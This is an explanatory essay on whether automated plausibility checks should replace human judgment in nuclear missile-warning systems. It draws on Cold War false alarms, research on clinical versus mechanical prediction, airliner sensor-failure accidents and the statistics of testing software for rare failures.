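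The American officers of 1979 and 1980 could also see that their sensors had detected nothing, which contradicted the displays. Such a contradiction is much harder to find when a real aircraft is in the sky and its silence is consistent with both an attack and an ordinary flight. The 1983 and 1995 alarms were also triggered by real signals, but they came in peacetime. None of the four alarms tested whether officers would reject a convincing nuclear alarm a few days after a real attack.

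## What is the case for leaving the doubting to software?

People may judge the same signal differently because of something they have just heard, as the police officers in Taylor's experiment did after a dispatcher mentioned a gun. A plausibility check in software uses only the inputs its designers chose, so a stray remark cannot change its result.

The case for software begins with its consistency. An automated check applies the same test at any hour and at any site. Neither fear nor the rank of someone who wants a different answer affects it. Engineers can inspect the check before anyone relies on it. They can also write it to hold back a warning until a second sensor confirms the threat, however alarming the first sensor's reading looks.

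### Consistency between judges

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. They distinguish it from bias, an error that most of the judges share. When underwriters at one insurance company independently priced identical cases, two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

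This kind of variation means that a warning system's threshold changes from shift to shift. If Petrov was right that his colleagues would have confirmed the attack in 1983, the Soviet system's response that night depended on his being on duty in place of a sick colleague.

Consistent software can still be wrong, however, and four copies of a faulty program will all make the same mistake at once, whereas four officers who make independent mistakes may notice that they disagree. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) describes this trade-off without drawing attention to it. NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed warning data differently, so their assessments of an attack could differ and cause momentary confusion. The Air Force planned to replace them with a standard system, which would end the confusion but create a common source of error.

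Inspection also has limits, because an auditor can read a short check line by line but may not be able to foresee everything the rest of the system will feed into it. According to GAO, NORAD's system in 1981 had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

### Mechanical and clinical prediction

Psychologists have studied whether fixed rules are also more accurate than experts. They compare mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts of a case, with clinical prediction, in which an expert combines them informally. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable to each man. Three prison psychiatrists predicted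 successes slightly better than his count did, but were much worse at predicting failures and left many cases undecided.

For his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method matched or beat the experts in every study, although several of the experts had extra information. In one, college counsellors predicted students' grades from interviews, personality tests and long questionnaires. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

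A much larger review followed. Grove and Meehl summarise its results for 136 studies of health and human behaviour, counting a method as better only if the difference was roughly that between 50% and 60% correct:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Experts better | 8 |

The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and experience and training made little difference to how the experts compared with the rules. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10%. The methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

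None of this research concerned attack warnings, and some of it applies only loosely, because the best rules were equations with weights fitted to known outcomes, which missile warning lacks. But engineers' plausibility checks resemble some of the cruder rules that did well. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment, a researcher named Wittman used her judgment to choose weights for 30 variables, drawing on earlier studies. Across all 343 patients, her scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the scale's inputs were the psychiatrists' impressions, which suggests having people make the observations and a rule combine them.

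The review also excluded comparisons in which experts could skip hard cases but the formula could not. This made the comparison fair, but a warning officer's most useful option may be to say that it is too early to tell. The research therefore gives stronger support to rules for weighing evidence than to rules for deciding when to stop collecting it.

### The 1980 operators' reasons as code

American officers gave three reasons for rejecting the false warnings of June 1980, and software could test for each of them. The table compares those possible checks with the main repairs that Hart and Goldwater later listed.

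| Officers' reason | Equivalent check | Actual repair |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors showed no missiles | Reject a count that matches no sensor detections | Programs to compare each outgoing message with the data that went into it; an instruction to SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data |
| The numbers followed no logical sequence | Reject counts that appear or vanish faster than real missiles could | None listed |
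| Command posts received different numbers | Reject a warning unless every post has the same one | A display at NORAD of its outgoing messages; monitors that sound an alarm when a line carries an active warning |

Matching the count to the sensor data is the most useful of these checks, but its value depends on where the software gets that data. In June 1980 the fault arose after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis, so comparing the outgoing message with their results would have exposed it. In November 1979 the false data were already inside those computers, so the same comparison would have found a match. SAC's new instruction was better here because it used data that had not passed through NORAD.

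A sequence check could have caught the error when a Pentagon display showed 220 missiles as already landed. NORAD's computers also handled reports of nuclear detonations, so a program could have checked those reports for the explosions.

Requiring every post to have the same numbers would have been dangerous, at least while the posts used different software. GAO's 1986 finding means that a real attack could have produced different assessments at different posts, and this check would have dismissed it as a false alarm.

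NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect data that have changed in transmission. The sender treats the message as a long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. Real systems use a special form of binary division, but ordinary arithmetic shows how it works:

1. A message reporting 000 missiles begins with a 1, so it forms the number 1000. Dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 30, and the sender transmits both 1000 and 30.
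2. A fault on the way changes 000 to 200. The receiver divides 1200 by 97, gets 36 instead of 30, and rejects the message.
3. If the fault changes 000 to 200 before the sender does the division, the sender transmits 1200 and 36. The receiver also gets 36 and accepts the message.

An error can also go undetected by chance if it leaves the remainder unchanged, as 1097 would here. With a 16-bit remainder, about one random error in 65,000 does this. The third step is a more serious limitation, because a longer remainder would not help. The check shows that the message arrived as the sender encoded it, not that an attack is happening. It could have caught the bad chip of June 1980 only if NORAD had calculated the remainder before the message reached that chip. It would have passed the simulated attack of November 1979.

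The change to the filler message was simpler and perhaps better. The Pentagon described the old one as "faulty message design", according to the National Security Archive. The new test message reported only the state of the communications system, so a faulty chip had no missile count to corrupt. This removed a source of false alarms without requiring a person or program to recognise a false alarm.

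To fix the November problem, NORAD acquired the separate test computers it had earlier failed to get funded. The facility cost $16 million, and GAO expected it to prevent test data from entering the live system again.

GAO blamed the failures on procedural errors and "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". This finding supports the case for software, at least for equipment faults. But the first software fix NORAD tried after 3 June did not stop the second alarm on 6 June, and several of the lasting repairs gave people more to do. NORAD's commander, for example, now had to release every outgoing warning himself.

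Instructions to duty officers also have the advantage of being quick to introduce. By 1984, many changes to NORAD's software took 18 to 24 months, according to an Air Force document that GAO quoted. A known flaw in a software check could keep producing the same wrong answer for that long.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

The most important rule that software could enforce is dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack. Software could apply it by matching the time and place of each satellite detection to a radar track. The rule became practical only in the 1970s. The United States put its first operational infrared warning satellite into orbit in 1971, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in their official history for the Defense Department, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. The satellites were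 attractive partly because they could confirm or contradict the other sensors.

Suppose that each of two sensors gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100 quiet intervals. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same interval with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now add a common cause that makes both sensors wrong in 1 of every 1,000 intervals. In the remaining 999, they can still be wrong together by coincidence. The total probability is

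0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011, or about 1.1 in 1,000.

This is 11 times the rate expected if the sensors erred independently, and the common cause accounts for about ten in every eleven of these double false alarms. Making either sensor more accurate would barely reduce the total. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness and requiring all three to agree would lower it only from 1.1 to 1.0 in 1,000.

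Requiring both sensors to agree also increases missed attacks. Suppose each sensor fails to detect 5% of real attacks, again independently. The probability that both detect an attack is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the agreement rule misses nearly 10% of attacks. The following table compares this rule with some alternatives, assuming that the common cause affects every sensor.

| Rule for accepting an attack | False alarms per 1,000 quiet intervals, if independent | With the common cause | Real attacks missed |
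|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10 | 11 | 5% |
| Either of two | 19.9 | 20.9 | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7% |

A two-out-of-three rule is the best compromise here, but it requires a third kind of sensor that covers the same area. It could also lose its advantage if one event, such as an attack on the communication lines, stopped several sensors from reporting at once.

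The assumed 5% is close to the miss rate of about 6% for one American system, which detected missiles by their disturbance of radio signals. In 1966 and 1967 it picked up 198 of 210 Soviet test launches. That rate is for single launches, and a sensor that misses 6% of missiles would almost certainly detect some of a salvo of hundreds, so the additional misses matter mainly for small attacks.

The common cause also affects how much an officer should believe a confirmed warning. With independent errors, agreement between two sensors has a likelihood ratio of 0.9025 ÷ 0.0001, or about 9,000. With the common cause, the ratio is about 820. If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the first ratio raises it to about 47% and the second to about 8%. A program can do this arithmetic perfectly, but somebody has to think of the common cause and estimate how often it occurs. They can estimate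 the rate of independent errors from each sensor's record, but a common cause may never have happened before.

### The Moon and the broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on rules, which is that one fact outside a rule can make its answer worthless. In his example, a rule predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has broken his leg.

On 5 October 1960, the rising Moon set off a false alarm in the American warning system. The radar at Thule, in Greenland, had begun operating five days earlier. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that its signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%. The radar had detected its own pulses returning from the Moon, a possibility nobody had considered when designing the system. The 99.9% could therefore have been correct only if the designers had considered every possible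 explanation for the signals.

Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that the echoes took 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles. An echo from the limit of the radar's range, about 3,000 miles away, returns in about 0.03 seconds. The radar presumably sent many pulses while the first was still on its way to the Moon, and its computers matched the late echo to the wrong pulse.

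The officers' reaction is less certain. Time describes "a frantic flap", with bombers waiting on the runways, and Wright notes that some accounts describe panic and others a calm check. Wainstein and colleagues say only that the computers predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Their account is probably more reliable because it is an official history, but they also had less reason to dwell on any confusion.

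In a popular version of the story, NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York. This would be a good example of a broken leg. Few engineers would have made a head of government's location an input to a radar program, but any officer could see why it mattered. The story may well be true, but its retellings are not always careful. For instance, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* dates the start of the alarm to the day the radar became active, five days after the date in the official history.

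The better evidence came from the computers, which gave no impact points. A check that rejected any alarm without an impact point would have rejected the one caused by the Moon, even if its designer had never considered the Moon. A dual phenomenology rule would also have rejected it if the satellites had existed, because they would have detected no rocket plumes over the Soviet Union. A general check can therefore reject false alarms that its designers did not foresee, as long as those alarms fail the test.

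But general checks can go out of date. By 1967 the Soviet Union was testing a weapon that would enter orbit before descending on its target. Until it began to descend, its path might have had no impact point, so a check written to exclude the Moon could have excluded this weapon too. A person who had read about the Soviet tests could have allowed for this immediately, but a program would have had to be revised. In 1960, after people had identified the cause, engineers added a filter against echoes from the Moon within a few weeks.

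In the journal *Survival*, Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues more broadly against relying on machines. According to the Russian outlet RTVI, he cites the Moon alarm and Petrov's decision as evidence that human judgment has repeatedly prevented disaster, and argues that AI performs badly in new situations. His main concern is software that would decide to launch missiles. His argument applies less strongly to software that can only reject warnings, because it cannot start a war on its own. Such software could still dismiss a real attack in a situation nobody had foreseen.

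### Overriding a good rule

The usual reply to the broken-leg objection is that people see exceptions where there are none. *Paul Meehl*, a biographical article, explains that a broken leg is an unusually clear reason to override a rule because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the question. Meehl thought clinicians rarely had information that good, so they could rarely justify ignoring a valid prediction.

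The 136 studies support him indirectly. In most of them, the experts had all the information the rule used, and more. If they had often known something decisive that the rule left out, and had used it well, they should have beaten the rule in more than eight studies.

Even a small rate of mistaken overrides can cancel the benefit of the correct ones. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 1 of every 100 cases, and a supervisor catches 90% of its mistakes but also reverses 2% of its correct answers. For every 100 cases, 0.1 of the rule's mistakes remain and the supervisor adds about 2 new ones, so the total error rate roughly doubles. To improve on the rule, the supervisor would have to reverse fewer than about 0.9% of its correct answers.

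People have also judged unfamiliar events to be more alarming than they were. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, when satellites first carried infrared sensors, someone mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser jamming one of them.

This calculation counts all errors equally, which would be a mistake in missile warning. An officer who wrongly revives an alarm that the software rejected could contribute to a mistaken launch, while one who wrongly rejects an alarm that it accepted could miss a real attack. A command that feared a mistaken launch more could let officers reject warnings that the software had accepted, but not revive ones it had rejected. The officers could then still act on a fact like Khrushchev's visit to New York, provided it suggested that no attack was under way.

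### Can a check wait if missiles may be coming?

A coded check will not skip a step under pressure from the people on duty, but the time available still depends on how long the missiles are in flight. Wainstein and colleagues estimate that satellites could give perhaps 27 minutes' warning of land-based missiles flying over the pole, and the northern radars about 15. Waiting for the radars would therefore use up about 12 minutes. The remaining 15 would still exceed the three to seven minutes that, according to Gates, Brzezinski believed a president had for the decision.

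Missiles from submarines leave much less time. The coastal radars of the late 1960s could give only three to seven minutes' warning, so waiting for them to confirm an attack might leave time only for the decision itself. Software cannot shorten that wait, because a missile must first rise above the radar's horizon, but it can help with tests that use data already on hand. It can compare a message with the sensor data in a fraction of a second, whereas SAC's officers had to telephone NORAD.

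Designers therefore have to specify what the check does if confirmation does not arrive by a set time. If it rejects the warning, an enemy could hide an attack by first destroying the radar. If it accepts the warning, it has only delayed the alarm and left people less time to examine it. It could instead pass the warning on immediately, marked as unconfirmed, but officers would then have to judge whether it was false.

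The pressure to hurry can also affect the software's design. American war planners long prioritized striking their targets as fast as possible after a warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Such planners would have reason to set a short time limit or omit the wait. But they would at least make that choice in peacetime, when others could examine it and object.

The limit can vary with the response. Wainstein and colleagues point out that bombers could take off on an ambiguous warning and return, which missiles could not do. After June 1980, NORAD's commander had to judge that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Software could follow the same principle, allowing crews to start engines on one sensor's report but requiring confirmation for anything irreversible. A government committed to launch on warning would still have to set a deadline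 for that confirmation before impact, while one whose forces could survive an attack could wait for explosions to confirm it.

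## What happens when aircraft software trusts a bad sensor?

An airliner's flight computers run plausibility checks many times a second. When one of these checks contributes to an accident, an official inquiry usually reconstructs what the software did. Accidents between 2008 and 2019 show several ways these checks can fail.

### The angle-of-attack sensor

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point. Beyond that point the wing stalls, meaning that the air no longer follows its upper surface and much of the lift disappears. On most airliners, small vanes on the sides of the nose swing into line with the airflow, and the aircraft's computers read their positions.

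Some flight computers push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too large. A sensor that reads too high causes a false alarm, and the software may put an aircraft that was flying normally into a dive. If the sensor reads too low, the software misses the danger and does nothing while the aircraft stalls.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software originally used only one at a time. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle seemed too large. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) gives the death toll as 189.

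Each time the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again because the sensor still showed a high angle. The software did not treat the pilots' repeated corrections as a sign that the reading might be wrong, or compare the reading with the other sensor's. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), listed reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

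Boeing was in effect relying on the pilots as the second check. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that it had not looked at repeated false activations. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and AP reports that nobody had told them how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

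After the crash, Boeing and the American regulator, the FAA, told pilots how to switch the system off, but the aircraft kept flying with the same software. Less than five months later, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

Boeing's redesigned software compares readings from the two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ too much. MCAS can also push the nose down only once for each high reading. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019) adds that Boeing improved its manuals and pilot training. Two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, a limitation Boeing could accept because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

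### XL Airways 888T

With three sensors, software can take a majority vote, which assumes that two will rarely be wrong in the same way. That assumption failed on 27 November 2008 aboard an Airbus A320 leased by XL Airways Germany. The aircraft had taken off from Perpignan, in southern France, to have its systems checked before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. Maintenance technicians had rinsed it before the flight without properly protecting the sensors. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) explains that water got into two of them and froze at altitude. According to BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was in level flight at about 32,000 feet.

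The two sensors had frozen at similar angles, so the software used their readings and rejected those from the one that still worked. The frozen readings would also have looked normal at first because the angles were suitable for cruising. When the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its stall protection, the true angle rose but the frozen readings stayed the same. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had disabled the protection. The crew lost control at a relatively low altitude, and all seven people on board died.

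The pilots did not know about the ice, but they could still have avoided the stall if they had used the speeds listed in their programme of checks to decide when to stop. Flight Safety Foundation notes that they lacked training and experience in this kind of flight. The European Union later adopted specific operating rules for maintenance check flights.

Airbus already knew that two wrong sensors could outvote a correct one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) describes an A340 test flight in December 1991 that used the A320's algorithm. Two sensors on one side were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side.

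For the A330 and A340, Airbus used equipment manufacturers' analyses of how their units could fail to calculate that the probability of two units sending false high readings at once was below one in a billion per flight hour. Such a calculation can be right about two units failing separately and still omit a single cause that affects both, such as a technician spraying them with a hose.

### Qantas 72

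Airbus replaced the algorithm on the A330 and A340 after the 1991 test flight, but the new one had a different flaw. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured.

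The vanes were working, but one of the three units that process their data had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, without marking them as invalid. It was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. As in June 1980, the fault was in the equipment that prepared the message.

The flight computers read all three angles 25 times a second and processed them as follows:

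1. They compared each angle with the median, the middle of the three values. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and ignored new readings from both.
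4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting the change. They then returned to step 2.

A single short spike ended before step 4, and a lasting error led to rejection under step 1. But two short spikes could pass both tests if the second was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The table shows a simplified version of what happened, using angles from Airbus's simulation.

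| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (false) | 2.3° | About 26° |

The computers treated the 26° value as a sign of an approaching stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain could not have changed the aircraft's pitch with his sidestick.

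The median of the three sensors' readings would have stayed near 2.3° throughout. Airbus had not used it because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side, where both could give wrong readings if the aircraft flew slightly sideways. Airbus thought the aircraft could rely on an old angle for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so after that the software took whatever reading came next. Designers of a missile-warning check face a similar problem when confirmation does not arrive by the deadline.

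After the first drop, a backup computer took over, but it used the same algorithm and commanded a second, smaller drop less than three minutes later. Each computer also had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both programs had the same flaw.

Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis had not identified repeated spikes either. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically testing all types of input, especially at the transitions between the algorithm's modes. Testing a whole control system this way would have been a lot of work, but testing one small change was more practical.

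The filter had otherwise worked very well. It removed almost all the spikes on the day of the accident, and in 2006 the same aircraft had them for half an hour with no reported effect on its flight path. The ATSB knew of no other such failure in over 28 million flight hours.

Within eight days, Airbus issued a procedure telling pilots to switch off a unit that showed the warning signs. It then removed the 1.2-second hold and added a test for repeated oscillation, so that the computers would reject a unit that kept producing spikes. It also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and corrected several of the algorithms.

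### Air France 447

On Air France Flight 447, the software correctly rejected bad data, but the aircraft still crashed. The data came from pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes while the A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. *BEA's Final Report (2012)* describes a temporary inconsistency between the measured speeds. The computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust control and switched to a simpler control mode with less protection against a stall. Flight Safety Foundation points out that the computers were designed to do this.

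The captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls made large rolling movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees within 10 seconds, which the investigators attributed to startle and emotional shock. The aircraft left its safe flying range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to *AVweb's Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. All 228 people on board died.

The other co-pilot had said they had lost the airspeed readings, but neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. According to AVweb, neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The cockpit displays did not clearly show that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The crew knew the autopilot had disconnected, but had to work out why and which instruments they could trust.

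The Qantas captain dealt with a similar handover more successfully. When his autopilot disconnected and his speed and altitude readings began to fluctuate, he compared them with the first officer's display and the standby instruments and flew by those. But he had clear daylight and two good sets of instruments, while on the Air France flight ice had also affected the standby airspeed reading.

European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of pitot probe fitted to the Air France aircraft. Pilots also received more training in manual flying at high altitude and in stall recovery. Handovers from automation to pilots at difficult moments remain a concern. *CBS News' FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a fault that could disengage automated flight guidance during an aborted landing.

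### The Airbus recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *FlightGlobal's JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that US investigators counted 22 injuries. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt critical flight-control data.

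The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little height. But *Clyde & Co's Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption (2025)* reports that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could have exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. According to *Reuters' Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident (2025)*, industry sources expected the recall to involve some 6,000 jets, over half the global fleet.

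For about two-thirds of these aircraft, the repair was a return to an earlier software version and took around two hours, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. If the earlier version was enough to protect them, the update probably introduced the weakness. The suspected fault was in a computer that turns control inputs into movements of the elevators and ailerons, so agreement among the sensors would not have prevented it.

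The ATSB considered a high-energy particle as a possible trigger for the Qantas spikes but had too little evidence to decide. It warned in 2011 that aircraft certification had no specific requirements for this hazard.

### Lessons for military warning

The MAX crashes suggest that software should compare independent sources before acting, but the right response when they disagree depends on the harm that doing nothing could cause. MCAS can stay off when its sensors disagree, but a missile-warning program that discarded every disputed alarm might miss a real attack. Such a program should pass disputed alarms to officers, marked as unconfirmed.

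Designers should also consider what their sources have in common, because one common cause can account for most double false alarms, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Two infrared satellites that use the same software, plus a radar, do not provide three independent readings. Under a two-out-of-three rule, an error in that software could make both satellites report missiles and outvote a radar that correctly showed none.

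Tests need to cover patterns of readings as well as individual values. The American satellites' rule also depends on timing, because it compares bright spots 10 seconds apart. Testing such a rule only with steady lights and single flashes would not show engineers what it does when one cloud's reflection fades just as another appears in the next square. In the XL Airways accident, each frozen value was plausible, but neither changed as the aircraft slowed, which a program could check for.

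Designers should plan the handover from software to officers as carefully as the filter that rejects bad data. Software that rejects a sensor's data should show officers what it rejected, why, and which sources still seem reliable. Officers should practise with failures they are not expecting, because an assumed reaction time, like the three seconds Boeing used, may be wrong. The software should also alert them before its checks have used up most of the warning time.

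### Where the analogy fails

Aviation has far more experience to learn from than missile warning does. The Qantas failure appeared once in 28 million flight hours, and a single warning centre working around the clock would take about 3,200 years to run for that many hours. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators can usually recover a detailed recording after an accident. Missile-warning engineers have no record of real attacks to compare their software's decisions against.

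An aircraft also often has a safer fallback, because computers that reject a sensor's data can switch off a protection and let the pilots fly without it. A warning centre that stops trusting its satellites still has to decide whether missiles are coming. However, its officers usually have minutes, so they often have more opportunity to correct the software than pilots do. The Qantas crew, for example, had no time to stop the first drop.

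The largest difference is deception. Apart from false satellite-navigation signals near war zones, airliners mostly face hazards such as ice, water and radiation, which do not adapt to the software. The Qantas spikes got through because their timing happened to match a gap in the filter. An enemy who knew about such a gap could time false signals to match it, and millions of hours without a failure would then be little reassurance.

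Secrecy also complicates the repair. The ATSB could publish the flawed algorithm in detail so that other engineers could learn from it, but a military command that published its filters would help anyone trying to get a false trigger past them.

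## Can a filter be tested if no real attack ever comes?

A filter for missile warnings can fail by accepting a false alarm or by rejecting a real attack. Peacetime records can only measure how often it accepts false alarms, because no peacetime signal comes from an attack. A program that rejected every signal would have had a perfect record throughout the Cold War, even though it would also have rejected a real attack.

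### The rule of three

A record without failures limits how common failures can be. Suppose that a filter fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

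The American conference records allow a rough estimate of the failure rate. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in eighteen months over detections that might have threatened North America. None led to a missile attack conference. If a failure means convening that conference over a false alarm, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 147, or about 2%.

This is not very reassuring, because such detections were arriving at a rate of 138 a year in the first half of 1980, and a 2% failure rate would have meant nearly three mistaken attack conferences a year. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure and as a trial. Four incidents went as far as a threat assessment conference, and counting those as failures raises the upper bound to about 6%. Adding the 3,703 routine conferences as trials, and counting only attack conferences as failures, lowers the bound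 to less than 0.1%. But hardly anyone suspected an attack in those cases, so they were easy to reject.

The 147 conferences were probably not independent either. The same officers, computers and checklists handled many of them, and one cause could produce several alarms, as the faulty chip did on 3 and 6 June. If the conferences came in groups of seven with a shared cause, there would be only 21 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 14%. All of the conferences also took place when the superpowers were not at war with each other, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would judge an alarm during such a war.

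For missed attacks, *n* is zero because the record contains no real attacks. The rule therefore gives no bound on the miss rate, since even a filter that would miss every attack could have the same record.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose nothing else can catch the filter's mistakes, and a government wants at most a 1% chance that the filter will accept a false alarm in the next 50 years. At 138 possible threats a year, the filter would judge 6,900 in that time, so its failure rate would have to be below about 1.4 in a million.

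| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed at 138 trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 2 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 220 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 22,000 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

Engineers face the same difficulty with aircraft software, even though aviation has a much larger record. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

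Having several programs vote on the answer does not avoid the problem. If three programs each make an error once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in the same run about three times in a trillion. But engineers would have to show that the errors are independent, and shared errors may be extremely rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared error occurs once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably find no shared error. The testers might then assume independence and estimate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

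Shared errors are also a practical problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning to ask what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, and assumes a constant failure rate, the probability of surviving another period *t* after a failure-free period *t*₀ is

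*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If all we know about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is 50%. By the same formula, someone who knew only that a warning network had gone 60 years without causing a war would give it even odds of lasting another 60. Evidence from outside that record could justify more confidence.

Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on, because the common faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which testing for almost 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier record may no longer apply after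 an update.

### Can faster testing solve the problem?

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in real life but can be tested quickly, because engineers may be able to run enough trials. The final assessment of a missile warning appears to fit. In 1980 a possible threat arrived only every two or three days, but a computer that needed a tenth of a second for each case could run three million cases in about three and a half days. The exception applies less well to the filters on the satellites, which process new data every few seconds.

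Butler and Finelli also warned that somebody has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, when they returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results were only as trustworthy as the test equipment and the method for judging the answers. For missile warning, someone would have to know what sensor data from a real attack would look like.

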